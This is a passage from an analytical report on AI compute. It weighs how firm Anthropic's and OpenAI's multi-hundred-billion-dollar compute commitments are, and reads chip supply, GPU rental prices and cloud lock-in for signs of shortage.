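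| $517 billion | September | Deals signed over 11 months | Unclear |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of commitments plus estimated TPU capacity for 2028–2031 | Includes an estimate |
| $750 billion | 20 October | Cloud contracts, chip leases and deals under negotiation | Maximum |
| About $800 billion | 28 October | All compute commitments | Approximate |

The lowest total is less firm than it sounds because it appears to include maximum contract values. Kahn reports that Anthropic had committed "at least" $475 billion, including $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. That $389.9 billion equals the three cloud minimums at the time, which came to $269.4 billion, plus the $120.5 billion maximum for SpaceX. Most of the remaining $85 billion is probably the "up to" value of contracts with two specialist AI clouds, Nscale and Lambda.

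The $517 billion figure comes from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, published before the prospectus was public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that the outlet's figure had reached about $530 billion by mid-October, and still put the SpaceX agreements at about $85 billion. Those agreements later increased to $120.5 billion.

Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion includes $125 billion to $150 billion of future TPU capacity, which Anthropic left out of its table of obligations. Forlini also dates the other $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which must be a mistake, because on that date Anthropic had $54.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not begun.

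The $750 billion first appeared in reports on a draft of the prospectus. Parekh divides it into about $450 billion of cloud contracts, more than $160 billion of TPU leases and up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation. Without the unsigned deals, the total was a little over $600 billion.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. That is close to the total of about $832 billion from three figures in the October filing: $265.6 billion of minimum purchases and $321.4 billion of leases at the end of June, and about $245 billion of minimums added since. Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures overlap, so this total may count some obligations twice.

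In the first amendment, Anthropic reported its own total of $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, substantially all for compute and infrastructure. Part of the increase was new business. Rijo notes that the Google minimum alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week. The second amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, and the final prospectus kept that figure.

Even this total is not all firm. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion was open to termination or depended on conditions such as a supplier finding money, buildings or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility.

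The $213.8 billion probably leaves out most of the SpaceX rent. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of it in the 12 months after September 2026, but SpaceX's full rent for June to September 2027 alone would be about $12 billion. Both agreements could have ended by then, so Anthropic must have either left this later rent out of the total or counted it as firm. If it counted it as firm, about $300 billion of the total could still disappear.

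### Whether Anthropic can pay

The payment schedule matters more than the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and that Anthropic projects $451.6 billion in payments before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic can cover the first year's commitments about 3.5 times over from its cash, short-term investments and two share sales. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then completed a share sale on 20 November at $83 a share, which brought in about $92 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). A private sale of shares to suppliers and other technology companies was worth another $26 billion.

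Anthropic's later payments depend on its revenue growing. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year, the commitments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. Compute costs were 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. To keep that share, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its third-quarter rate. Parekh reports that Anthropic projects $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, so the commitments fit its plan but leave little room for slower growth.

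Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considers possible. If growth were that low, compute would have to take a larger share of revenue. Anthropic's customers have also committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. Kahn reports that in June, customer contracts covered about $10.8 billion of future revenue, and many customers can reduce their use or leave at short notice.

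### OpenAI's investor figures

OpenAI's best-known totals are at the lowest stage of firmness. In February 2026 it told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a presentation OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal gave about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030.

The second figure is 43% higher, but OpenAI did not necessarily sign $256 billion of contracts in those five months. The February target was for compute, while the July figure covers computing power and infrastructure, so a wider definition may explain part of the difference. The purpose of each figure may also matter, since OpenAI presented the February target as more moderate than its earlier plans and wrote the July presentation for a company it hoped to make a deal with.

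OpenAI's $856 billion and Anthropic's $900.9 billion are not directly comparable. OpenAI's figure is a forecast of all its spending to 2030, whether or not it is under contract, while Anthropic's covers signed contracts, some of which last until 2045. Anthropic's comparable figure to 2030 is $451.6 billion, though further deals will probably raise it.

### From $920 million a month to an hourly price

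Converting a contract's value into capacity requires an hourly price, which an analyst can work out from Google's rental of 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX. The rent of $920 million a month comes to $11.04 billion a year:

price per GPU-hour = $11.04 billion ÷ (110,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $11.50

If the GPUs are Blackwells, that is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. The table compares this with three other prices.

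| Contract | Price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|
| Google and SpaceX, from October 2026 | $4.50 |
| Anthropic and SpaceX, June 2026 terms | About $3.30 |
| Three-year H100 contracts, August 2025 | $1.30 |
| Long-term chip lease for a 245 MW site, 2026 estimate | $0.90–1.15 |

Anthropic's June terms covered about 325,000 GPUs, or $5.27 per GPU-hour. The $3.30 figure assumes that Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100e) and that the other 95,000 or so GPUs were Blackwells in Colossus 2. The last row uses an analyst's estimate, cited by Parekh, that leasing the chips for a Louisiana site would cost roughly $200 million a month. That row also assumes that each megawatt of IT power runs about 980 to 1,210 H100e.

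Google is therefore paying about 3.5 times the long-term price of August 2025. If reports had miscounted two-GPU units as single GPUs, the true price per GPU would be half as high. That is unlikely because SpaceX's first GB200 cluster at Colossus 2 draws about 1,900 W per chip, which fits single GPUs. This assumes Google's batch is similar to that cluster.

Scarcity and flexibility are more likely causes of the high price. Rental prices have risen since August 2025, and SpaceX could offer a large, finished cluster when most new capacity was still under construction. SpaceX says its cloud contracts typically last three years but can be cancelled on 90 days' notice, and a supplier that could lose a customer that quickly has reason to charge more. Google may also value Blackwell chips for their memory, which the H100e measure doesn't count. Anthropic's price supports the scarcity and flexibility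 explanations, because it was also well above long-term rates and came from the same supplier on similar terms.

The number of chips behind Anthropic's larger October agreements is not public, but it is limited by what SpaceX has, which was about 1.39 million H100e at its two Memphis sites in June. If SpaceX gave Google 278,000 of those and Anthropic the rest, $3.1 billion a month would be about $3.80 per H100e-hour. The price would be higher if SpaceX kept any of those chips for itself, unless it has added more since June.

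Anthropic's SpaceX rent of $37 billion a year buys about 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e at $3.80 to $4.50 per H100e-hour. The minimums in its Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts together average $34 billion a year, which would buy 3.0 to 3.4 million H100e at $1.15 to $1.30 per H100e-hour. The three cloud contracts provide about three times as much capacity for slightly less money.

### What sellers' accounts add

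Every commitment by a developer should also appear in the accounts of the company supplying the capacity. Backlog, the revenue a seller has contracted but not yet earned, is a good test of how firm a contract is. Under US accounting rules, a contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice without penalty normally adds only the notice period's revenue to backlog. If a seller announces a huge contract and its backlog barely grows, the customer can probably cancel it.

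Some companies publish their own measures instead. SB Energy, which is building data centres for OpenAI, reports a "backlog" of about $439 billion but expects to earn only about $1 billion of it within 24 months. SB Energy itself describes the backlog as "a hypothetical estimate based on management's assumptions" (quoted in *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That makes it much closer to an ambition than to a figure like Oracle's $664 billion, which follows the accounting rules.

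Comparing backlog with revenue shows how far the seller still has to grow. Oracle's backlog was 9.9 times its latest yearly revenue. Nscale had $103.4 billion of contracts at the end of August, about 3,100 times its 2025 revenue of $33 million, and only $2.6 billion of those contracts were active. Any company that signs long contracts before it builds will have a high ratio, so the ratio can't be used to predict whether Nscale will succeed. But Nscale has little record of delivering capacity on this scale, while Oracle already runs a large cloud business.

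Dependence on a few customers is another risk. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's contract value, so losing either would remove a large part of its future income. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum commitment is about 19% of Amazon's cloud backlog. US rules require companies to report any customer that provides at least 10% of a year's revenue, so they don't cover a customer that has signed a huge contract but not yet started paying.

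SpaceX's accounts show how the test works once payments begin. An unnamed "Customer B" provided $5.03 billion, or 34.5%, of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg reported that Customer B was Anthropic, which separately disclosed $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the same quarter. The similar amounts support Bloomberg's report, but neither company has confirmed it.

Adding up sellers' backlogs can count the same capacity more than once. At Lake Mariner in New York State, the developer TeraWulf leases buildings to Fluidstack, a data centre operator, which supplies the space to Anthropic. The rent for one building can therefore appear in both suppliers' contracts. Anthropic leases the TPUs it uses there from another company. The chip lease and the building lease are separate costs for the same computing capacity, so an analyst should add the two costs but count the megawatts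 only once.

Cloud companies also rent from one another. Nscale has contracts worth up to $43.8 billion with Microsoft. If Microsoft uses some of that capacity to serve Anthropic, the same chips fulfill both Nscale's contract with Microsoft and Microsoft's contract with Anthropic, so a delay at Nscale could also delay Anthropic's compute. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was arriving late.

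### Whether sellers can finance what they have sold

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can pay for much of their construction with income from their existing businesses, but smaller suppliers usually have to borrow against the contract. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traces nearly $50 billion of such debt for Anthropic's capacity and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

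About $34.5 billion of that debt pays for more than 1 GW of TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom doesn't protect, pays 8.5%. The unprotected lenders are also repaid last, so Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference in rates.

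Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay the rent. Lenders were therefore willing to finance Anthropic's growth when its revenue was much smaller, but most of that lending depended on a larger company's support.

Financing may have become harder to get since Epoch AI published this in August. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX competes with those companies. But SB Energy reportedly postponed its share sale in September because investors valued it below the $50 billion it wanted, and Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that suppliers' financing problems could delay or reduce contracted capacity. Epoch AI's evidence is strongest for suppliers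 backed by a company like Google or Broadcom, and weaker for those, such as Nscale, that still have to raise much of their money.

### From a headline to capacity per year

An analyst can turn an announced sum into expected capacity in six steps.

1. Find the buyer's or seller's filing and identify the stage of each part of the deal. Set aside ambitions and unsigned deals.
2. Separate payments for chips from payments for buildings and power. Most cloud contracts cover all three, but leases often cover only one.
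3. Use the payment schedule to find the amount due in each year. If there is no schedule, divide the total by the length of the contract and assume that less arrives in the early years.
4. Divide each year's payment by 8,760 hours and by a price per H100e-hour from a similar contract.
5. Reduce the result for the chance of cancellation and for late delivery.
6. Check that the seller has, or could finish in time, enough data centre capacity to hold the chips, and count each site once.

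The table applies the main steps to two of Anthropic's contracts for 2027. For SpaceX, it uses a 50% chance that the agreements end as early as possible, which is on average about four months into the year. For Microsoft, it counts a third of the capacity as arriving six months late, because about a third of the data centre projects due in 2025 missed their original dates.

| | SpaceX | Microsoft |
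|---|---|---|
| Headline | Up to $120.5 billion | At least $44.9 billion |
| Payments in 2027 if nothing changes | $37.2 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Assumed price per H100e-hour | $4.50 | $1.30 |
| Capacity if nothing changes | 940,000 H100e | 590,000 H100e |
| Expected average capacity in 2027 | 630,000 H100e | 490,000 H100e |

The SpaceX headline figure is 2.7 times the Microsoft one, but the expected capacity is only about 1.3 times as large. The SpaceX estimate depends mostly on whether either company gives notice. If neither does, Anthropic has 940,000 H100e all year, and if one does at the first opportunity, the average falls to about 310,000. The Microsoft estimate depends more on the price and on how quickly Microsoft adds capacity. It is probably too high for 2027, because the contract began only in November 2026 and the calculation spreads the payments evenly.

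The same method gives a rough check on Anthropic's 15 GW. At $1.15 to $1.30 per H100e-hour, its average commitment of $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030 would pay for 10 million to 12 million H100e. The 15 GW would power about 13 million H100e if it refers to whole buildings full of GB200s, or about 18 million if it refers to IT power. In the second case, Anthropic would need lower prices or further contracts to pay for it.

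## Early signs of shortage: parts, chip allocation and rental prices

Most of the chips Anthropic needs for its 15 GW of contracts have not been made yet. If factories cannot make enough of them, capacity will arrive late even if the contracts are firm. A shortage can appear in orders for parts months before it reaches a data centre, and later in the rental prices cloud companies charge.

### Wafers, memory and packaging

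Shortages of advanced logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory or packaging can limit how many accelerators factories make. TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's 2025 supply went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest AI chip designers.

| Part | Share used by the four designers | Time before the finished chip ships |
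|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | About 12% | About 16 weeks |
| High-bandwidth memory | Over 90% | At least 8 weeks |
| CoWoS packaging | Over 90% | About 8 weeks |

The four designers could double their use of advanced wafers by outbidding the makers of phone and PC processors, but they could only double their use of packaging if TSMC or a competitor added capacity. Epoch AI therefore concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on output in 2025.

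The packaging figure is stronger evidence of a shortage than the memory figure. Epoch AI divides the designers' use of packaging by TSMC's estimated capacity, so a share above 90% means the packaging lines were nearly full. For memory, it divides by the size of the market in dollars, based on figures from the memory maker Micron. Accelerators are the main use of this kind of memory, so their share would be high even if memory were plentiful.

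The wafer figure could also hide a shortage because it averages several generations of TSMC's manufacturing process. AI chips are moving quickly to 3nm, one of the newest generations, which phone and PC processors also use. The four designers' share of 3nm wafers alone could be well above 12%.

### The limit in late 2026

Memory is probably the tightest limit on chip supply now, followed closely by packaging. The market research firm TrendForce expected TSMC's CoWoS capacity to reach 120,000–140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and the supply gap to narrow from about 20% to about 10% over the year. techsoda cites these figures in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* and argues that the main constraint has moved from packaging to memory.

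If the gap is the share of demand that TSMC cannot meet, demand for packaging rose from about 88,000 wafers a month to about 144,000, or 65%. Capacity grew by about 86%, so TSMC was catching up but still could not meet demand.

Consistent with this, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June that its CoWoS packaging was "extremely tight and sold out through 2026", according to INDmoney's *TSMC’s Monopoly Isn’t Chips; It’s the Glue Holding AI Together*. A factory that falls 10% short of demand is still sold out, so being sold out doesn't indicate whether the shortage is getting better or worse. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, reports that TrendForce expects the packaging shortage to begin easing only slightly by 2027.

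Memory makers sell so far ahead that their statements can give up to a year's warning of a shortage. In December 2025, for example, Micron said it had already agreed on prices and volumes for all the high-bandwidth memory it would make in 2026. Such a statement shows that one company's output is fully committed, but it doesn't show how much more customers wanted to buy.

### Nvidia's purchase commitments

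Nvidia's orders to its suppliers give a longer view. Its supply commitments rose 40%, from $279 billion to $390 billion, in the quarter ending in October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That was twice the growth in Nvidia's revenue. In May, a wider measure that also includes inventory and prepayments totaled almost $145 billion, according to Financial News' *Nvidia's Supply Chain Investment Just Crossed $145 Billion* (2026).

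Memory accounted for $160 billion of the August total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. That is more than four times Micron's estimate of $35 billion for the entire high-bandwidth memory market in 2025. The comparison exaggerates Nvidia's share of supply, because its contracts cover several years and may include other kinds of memory, but it still suggests that Nvidia was worried about getting enough memory.

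It is tempting to read a 40% rise in commitments as a 40% rise in future chips, but the contract period matters. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that the supply agreements run through the end of the decade. Spread evenly over the three to four years that remain, $390 billion is roughly $95 billion to $125 billion a year. Nvidia's production costs were already running at about $117 billion a year in the October quarter:

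yearly production cost = $115.8 billion × (1 − 0.748) × 4 ≈ $117 billion

The commitments alone therefore don't show that output will grow. But Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in its next financial year, so the commitments are probably concentrated in the early years, or Nvidia plans to sign more.

Higher prices can also raise commitments without adding chips. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the current quarter. Production would then cost 28 to 29 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 25. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for next year.

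Agreements to build new capacity give the longest warning and are easier to interpret. In November Nvidia announced that Kinsus would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Kinsus is a Taiwanese company that makes substrates, the bases that connect packaged chips to circuit boards. Production should start in the second half of 2027 and reach the full target in the third quarter of 2028, nearly two years after the announcement. Nvidia is also expanding packaging with Amkor and SPIL. These agreements suggest that Nvidia expects packaging and substrates to stay scarce unless it acts.

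### Taiwanese monthly sales

TSMC's monthly sales are a more frequent indicator, because companies listed in Taiwan must publish each month's sales by the 10th of the next month. If a wafer is finished in early January and its chip is sold in mid-March, the January figure appears about five weeks before the sale, while TSMC's quarterly accounts come too late. If the wafer stage comes 16 weeks before shipment, as Epoch AI assumes in its study of parts, the monthly figure gives about 11 weeks' warning.

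TSMC's monthly sales figure combines all of its customers and processes. If accelerators use 12% of advanced wafers, a 25% increase in accelerator production adds only 3% to the number of advanced wafers. A new phone could have the same effect, as could a change in the exchange rate, since TSMC reports in Taiwan dollars but earns most of its revenue in US dollars. Monthly sales are therefore better for spotting a sudden fall in production than for measuring growth in AI chips.

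Foxconn and other Taiwanese server makers publish monthly sales too. These figures come too late to predict chip production, but they can reveal a problem in assembly. If TSMC's sales keep rising while server makers' sales stall, a shortage of other parts may be holding up finished chips.

### How Nvidia divides scarce chips

Nvidia has not published a formula for allocating chips when it cannot fill every order. In February 2024, Jensen Huang told investors that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and saw no reason to supply them before a customer's data centre was ready. A buyer that can prove it has power and space therefore has an advantage over one that can pay but has no site ready.

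Ordering early helps customers get chips because Nvidia has to reserve wafers, memory and packaging months before shipping, and early commitments make that easier to plan. Prepayment makes an order more credible, and Nvidia also pays some of its own suppliers in advance. There is no public information on how much a deposit improves a customer's place in the queue.

Nvidia has also supported smaller clouds directly. It invested in CoreWeave and agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others through April 2032. CoreWeave disclosed the agreement, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion, in September 2025. Such a promise helps a small cloud borrow money for chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's own cloud division mostly uses chips that Nvidia sold and then rented back. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which leaves about $150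 billion for customers.

Many analysts infer a strategic motive, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own accelerators and Nvidia benefits from having strong customers that do not. Nvidia's sales fit this theory. In the October quarter, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of data centre products, while AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, up 195% in a year. The growth rates imply that the second group's share rose from about 31% to 44% over that year.

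That shift doesn't prove that Nvidia favoured smaller clouds. Hyperscalers may instead have chosen to buy more of their own chips. They also rent from specialist clouds, as Microsoft does from Nscale, so some of the $47.5 billion may have met hyperscalers' demand indirectly.

Early deliveries are similarly ambiguous. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius as the clouds running the first racks of Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and Nebius, which may explain their early access, but they may also have been ready sooner than others. According to Kerravala, hyperscalers put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation.

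In June 2024 the French competition authority warned that chip suppliers could restrict supply or treat customers unequally, and it mentioned Nvidia's investments in clouds such as CoreWeave. It made no finding that Nvidia had broken the law. Press reports that year also described a US Justice Department inquiry into complaints that Nvidia penalised customers who bought rival chips. Nvidia responded that it wins on merit.

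### The shortage of 2023

The 2023 shortage shows that a queue can be a better sign of scarcity than a chip's selling price. Demand for H100s jumped after the launch of ChatGPT, and TSMC did not have enough capacity for CoWoS, the packaging they use. In September 2023 its chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said catching up would take about 18 months. By the end of 2024 TSMC had raised its CoWoS capacity about 2.6-fold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month to 35,000–40,000.

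As supply improved, the price of a one-year H100 rental fell by roughly a quarter, from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's central estimate of the H100's selling price fell only 8%, from $30,700 to $28,200. Nvidia seems to have handled the shortage mainly by making customers wait, so analysts who watched only its selling prices would have missed much of the change.

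Packaging remained scarce throughout this period, even while rents fell. The two can happen together because packaging limits how many new chips Nvidia can ship, while rents depend on customer demand relative to all the chips already running.

### What a GPU-hour costs

Rental indexes estimate a single price for a market of many private deals, using either completed transactions or advertised rates. The two can differ widely. In mid-October 2026, an index of H100 transactions at specialist AI clouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Few large customers pay the advertised rate. The median also came from 36 listings by 34 providers, so a tiny provider counted about as much as a large one.

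An index also has to separate types of contract. Spot customers rent by the hour and can leave at any time, so they usually pay more than customers on long contracts. The available H100 prices mix these types:

| Date | Price per H100-hour | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $3 | One-year rentals |
| 2024 | Low $2s | One-year rentals |
| August 2025 | $1.30 | Three-year contracts |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Transactions at specialist clouds |
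| October 2026 | $3.53 | Advertised rates |

An ageing chip should become cheaper to rent as faster ones arrive, yet the H100 cost more in October 2026 than in 2024. Even allowing for different contract terms, that points to scarcity. Because the contracts differ, however, the table does not show that rents doubled between August 2025 and October 2026.

Newer chips cost more to rent, even after adjusting for their speed. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives 28 November prices of $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200 and $10.85 for the B300, which has more memory. A B200 sold outside a GB200 system counts as about 2.3 H100e, so it rents for about $4.14 per H100e-hour. That is about 50% above the H100's transaction price in October and close to the $4.50 that Google is paying SpaceX. Analysts inferred the B200 and B300 prices from other market data,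 so these prices are weaker evidence than recorded deals.

The gap between spot and contract prices can also show what the market expects. If a B200 costs $9 an hour on the spot market and $7 on a one-year contract, cloud companies may expect rents to fall during the year, or they may just be offering a discount for guaranteed business. A change in the gap is more informative than its size, because the usual discount should stay fairly stable. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) describes data that allow this comparison for May and November 2026, though two months are too few to show a trend.

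### Strong demand or failed supply

GPU rental prices can rise because customers want more computing or because expected chips haven't arrived. Suppose each 1% rise in price reduces the GPU-hours customers want by 0.5%. If 10% of the expected capacity is late, prices must rise by about 20% to balance supply and demand. A 10% increase in demand has about the same effect, so an analyst can't tell the cause from the price alone.

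The number of chips in use can help explain why rental prices are rising. If prices and running capacity are both growing faster than expected, demand is the likely cause. If prices rise while capacity falls behind schedule, a supply problem is more likely. The analyst has to count running chips rather than chips sold, because sold chips can sit idle, as many GB200s did in early 2025.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the signs of shortage come mainly from rising demand. Nvidia's data centre revenue grew 21% in one quarter, and customers paid for 79% more tokens in November than in October, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). GPU rents rose over the same period. Late deliveries probably also contributed, including delays to some capacity that Microsoft rents.

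### Futures and forward prices

A futures contract on GPU rents would let a cloud company fix its income in advance and a developer fix its costs. Typically, the two sides agree on a price for a later month, and when that month arrives, one pays the other the difference between that price and an index of rental prices. If many companies traded such contracts, the prices would reflect their combined private knowledge of deliveries and demand.

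Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* belongs to a family of daily indexes that also covers rents for the H100, B200 and several other chips. The company sells an "implied forward curve" of estimated rents for future dates. This calculated curve is weaker evidence than a traded price because nobody has to risk money on it. Even a traded price would be reliable only with enough buyers and sellers, and any flaws in the index used for settlement would affect it too.

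### What customers notice

Customers may experience a shortage as usage limits, waits for new capacity or higher prices. In March 2025 OpenAI temporarily limited image generation after a surge in demand, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that its GPUs were "melting". That was fairly clear evidence of a shortage, though only at one company and for one product.

Other limits have several possible causes. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, saying that some users were running its coding tool continuously and others were sharing or reselling accounts. The limits saved computing power, but a company with plenty of chips might also stop customers from using far more than they pay for.

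The average price of model use can fall even when compute is scarce. In November 2026, while GPU rents were rising, the average price customers paid per token fell 39%. EconoTimes interprets this as stronger price competition, but customers switching to cheaper models could have had the same effect. For example, if customers use equal amounts of a $10 model and a $2 model, they pay an average of $6. If they triple their use of the cheaper one, the average falls to $4 although neither price has changed. Comparing the price of the same model over time avoids this problem.

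### Ranking the signals

The table orders the signals by how long before a chip's sale they appear.

| Signal | Warning before sale | Coverage | Risk of misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements to expand factories | 1–2 years | One part, often one customer | Medium: construction may run late |
| Nvidia's supply commitments | Months to years | Most of Nvidia's parts | High: prices and contract lengths change |
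| Memory makers' sales statements | Up to a year | Most of the memory market | Medium: unmet demand is unknown |
| TSMC's monthly sales | About 5–14 weeks | All of TSMC's customers | High: accelerators are a small part |
| Packaging capacity estimates | About 8 weeks | Most AI chips | Medium: TSMC publishes no figures |
| GPU rents | None | Chips rented on the open market | High: demand and supply look alike |
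| Usage limits and model prices | None | One developer or product | Very high: many other causes |

Memory makers' statements and packaging estimates are the most useful for forecasting chip production, because they cover most of the market and the parts most likely to limit output. They cannot be used to detect a shortage that begins after the chips leave the factory. On a November 2025 call, Nvidia's managers named power and financing as constraints alongside memory and chip manufacturing, according to VectorShift's summary. If a data centre has chips but no electricity, parts orders will still look strong, and rising rental prices may be the first public sign of the shortage.

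## Measuring dependence on a cloud provider

A chip shortage does the most harm to a developer that cannot move its work to another supplier. Cloud lock-in is the cost, delay or contractual restriction that hinders such a move. It has five main sources, and a developer that removes one can still be locked in by the others.

| Source of lock-in | What keeps the developer from leaving | Example |
|---|---|---|
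| Exclusive rights | The contract bars or restricts other suppliers | Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's computing until 2025 |
| Minimum payments | The developer would pay twice for the same work | Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon |
| Software for one kind of chip | Engineers must rewrite and retest programs | Code for Amazon's Trainium |
| Investment and loans | The supplier's money depends on using its capacity | Amazon's financing of Anthropic |
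| Sales through the supplier's platform | The developer could lose customers | Claude on Amazon's Bedrock |

Exclusive rights vary in strength. Full exclusivity stops a developer from using any other cloud provider. A right of first refusal lets the developer go elsewhere for capacity, but only after giving its current provider the chance to supply it.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, in July 2019 (Bass, 2019, *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI*). The two companies later loosened their terms in stages. Microsoft gave up its hold on OpenAI's computing before its hold on sales of OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

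| Date | Where OpenAI could get new computing capacity | Where its API could run |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Microsoft's Azure cloud only | Azure only |
| January 2025 | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declined to provide it | Azure only |
| October 2025 | Any supplier | Azure only, except for US national security customers |
| April 2026 | Any supplier | Any cloud |

Microsoft (2023) described Azure as the exclusive cloud for all of OpenAI's research, products and API services. Microsoft (2025) instead accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity and allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. GeekWire reported that this cleared the way for OpenAI to work with Oracle on the $500 billion Stargate project. OpenAI added Google's cloud in the summer of 2025.

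In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (Microsoft, 2025). A large purchase commitment replaced a legal restriction. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI, so it would profit from OpenAI's growth even if the work ran on a competitor's cloud.

OpenAI then signed its first agreement with Amazon, worth $38 billion, for clusters of Nvidia GPUs. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would expand the agreement by $100 billion over eight years, including about 2 GW of Trainium capacity (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $35 billion of that subject to conditions. Amazon also became the only outside cloud company that could distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents.

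Microsoft's remaining rights complicated this deal because Azure was still the exclusive host for OpenAI's "stateless" API, in which each request contains everything the model needs and the server stores nothing afterwards. OpenAI and Amazon planned a "stateful" service, which keeps an agent's context between steps. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* explains that this distinction also had a legal purpose, because a stateful service fell outside Microsoft's exclusive right. OpenAI confirmed that any stateless calls resulting from the Amazon partnership would still run on Azure. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

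Two months later, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to the API (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, although they still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, but OpenAI must keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap.

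OpenAI has also begun to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. In November 2026 TensorWave, a specialist AI cloud, agreed to supply it with 457 MW of AMD chips for six years. The first capacity should open in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028, according to *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026).

OpenAI's power capacity grew almost as fast in 2024, when Microsoft still had exclusive rights, as in 2025, so there is little sign that exclusivity slowed its growth. But large data centres usually take more than a year to build, so much of the effect of the January 2025 change to those rights would appear later.

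### Anthropic's chips and sales channels

Anthropic never relied on one kind of chip to the same extent. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Trainium2 chips provided about 46% of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025. The company has since added AMD chips.

Anthropic sells Claude through all three of the largest cloud companies. It pays them fees on nearly half of its sales, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Under this arrangement, Anthropic signs its own contracts with customers, which should make it easier to keep those customers if it has a dispute with one cloud company. But some businesses buy Claude through Amazon because they already have an Amazon account and security approvals, and they might switch to another model on Amazon's platform rather than follow Anthropic elsewhere.

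### The cost of moving between chips

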